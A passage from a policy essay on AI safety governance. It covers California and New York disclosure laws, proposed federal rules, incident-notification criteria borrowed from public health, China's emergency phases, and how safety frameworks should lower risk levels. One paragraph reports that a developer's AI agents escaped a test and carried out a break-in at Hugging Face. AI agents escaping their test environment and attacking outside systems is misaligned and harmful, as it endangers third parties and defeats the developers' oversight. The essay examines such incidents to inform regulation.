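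Others want a ban instead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. A ban would still need a test for "too powerful", so it would face the same measurement problem as a graded system. Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

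### What state laws require

California's law has been in force since January 2026. It requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when it releases a new advanced model. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A violation can cost the developer up to $1 million.

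New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows 72 hours to report an incident. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, both states require published frameworks and system cards. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* names a third transparency bill that Anthropic backed, SB 315 in Illinois.

California and New York let developers choose their own thresholds, and neither state requires approval before a release. Their laws make a company's promises enforceable, which also gives the company a reason to promise less. The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have each written a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework covers practices beyond what the law requires and may define catastrophic risk differently, but still calls that framework the foundation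 of its approach. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a company will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another that it actually uses.

A company may have good reasons to keep a legal document separate from its voluntary policy, since the law's definitions may differ from its own. But if only the legal document counts as the framework under California's law, the company may be able to weaken its voluntary policy without publishing a justification.

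In June 2026 Anthropic proposed going further with federal rules. These would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. A government agency could block models that posed unacceptable risks.

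### When governments should escalate

Reporting to a state office leaves open when national governments should become involved and when they should tell one another. Public health has a written procedure for this in the International Health Regulations. Officials check an event against four criteria: it has a serious impact, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the event meets at least two, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours.

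The attack on Hugging Face shows how similar questions might work for AI. It was unusual, and it could plausibly have spread across borders because developers around the world download files from the site. Its impact was small, and it led to no trade restrictions. Two yes answers out of four would have qualified it for notification. A rule that counted only deaths or financial damage would have missed it, although other governments had good reason to want to know that a developer's agents had escaped from a test.

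Notification imposes little burden, so a government can require it on weaker evidence. It should require stronger evidence before ordering companies to shut models down, as WHO does before it declares an emergency. The notification deadline also needs a clear starting point. The break-in happened between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A 15-day deadline counted from then would have fallen on 4 August, three weeks after the attack.

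The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei welcomed. Unless they also agree on criteria for which incidents to report, each government will decide for itself what the other needs to know.

Chinese authorities are extending the country's general emergency system to AI. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergencies into four phases, and safety frameworks fit the early phases best.

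| Phase | In China's system | Counterpart in a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparation | Risk surveys, emergency plans, drills | Capability thresholds, safeguards chosen beforehand |
| Monitoring and early warning | Four levels of warning: blue, yellow, orange and red | Tests, forecasts and alert thresholds |
| Response and rescue | Officials direct the response according to the grade of the emergency | Pausing or withdrawing a model; usually nothing on help for victims |
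| Recovery and reconstruction | Repairs, aid and an investigation | Very little |

A Chinese developer could therefore use capability tests to supply the warnings that the second phase needs. The main difference is that in China the government issues a public warning and directs the response, whereas most safety frameworks leave both to the company.

China and California also grade severity on very different scales. China puts a workplace accident in its top grade if it kills at least 30 people or causes direct losses of 100 million yuan, about $14 million. California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that cost $100 million could be in China's top grade but below California's threshold, so two governments using a shared channel would first have to agree on what counts as serious.

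### Stepping a level down

When nobody has said how an alert ends, it can last for years, as the orange terrorism alert did. AI frameworks are mostly vague about this too. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, it said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model had not reached the threshold, but it didn't specify the tests or a date. OpenAI's clause about competitors allows it to lower its requirements, but for a reason unrelated to its own model's capabilities. None of the three frameworks in the table of levels appears to specify a test result, a deadline and an approver for lowering a rating.

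The closest example so far of stepping down a response is the end of a pause. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and its safeguards. That is a good method, but small runs give limited assurance. If 3,000 monitored trials produce no serious violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a full run with a million trials would contain about 1,000 violations. Before restarting, a company should work out how many violations its monitoring and containment could handle, and test until it can rule out more than that.

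A company may lower a level for several reasons, and they don't deserve equal treatment. Better tests may show that a model never had the skill, which means the risk was lower than the company thought. A new vaccine or a widely installed software patch may lower the risk by reducing the harm that the skill can do. A competitor's release, by contrast, makes the company's own safeguards less useful while raising the total risk. A framework that allows all of these reasons should at least require the company to announce which one it is relying on.

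Lowering a level should also require stronger evidence than raising it. Suppose a company raises a model's level after it completes at least three of ten simulated attacks. A model with a true success rate of 30% would complete fewer than three in 38% of repeat tests, so a company that lowered the level after one such result would often do so because of chance. The company could instead require 59 straight failures, enough to rule out a 5% success rate. A model with a 30% success rate would almost never fail 59 times in a row. The extra runs would cost thousands of dollars at the prices AISI reported.

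Temporary measures need similar conditions. Anthropic's 14-day wait ends on a fixed date whether or not researchers have finished examining the model. Amodei's proposed law is better on this point, since it would let the responsible agency extend the wait. A framework could list the tests that must be complete before a measure expires and name an outside evaluator who must approve ending it. The company could still raise a level without asking anyone, because delay is most dangerous when a level needs to go up and the company has little to gain from a false alarm.
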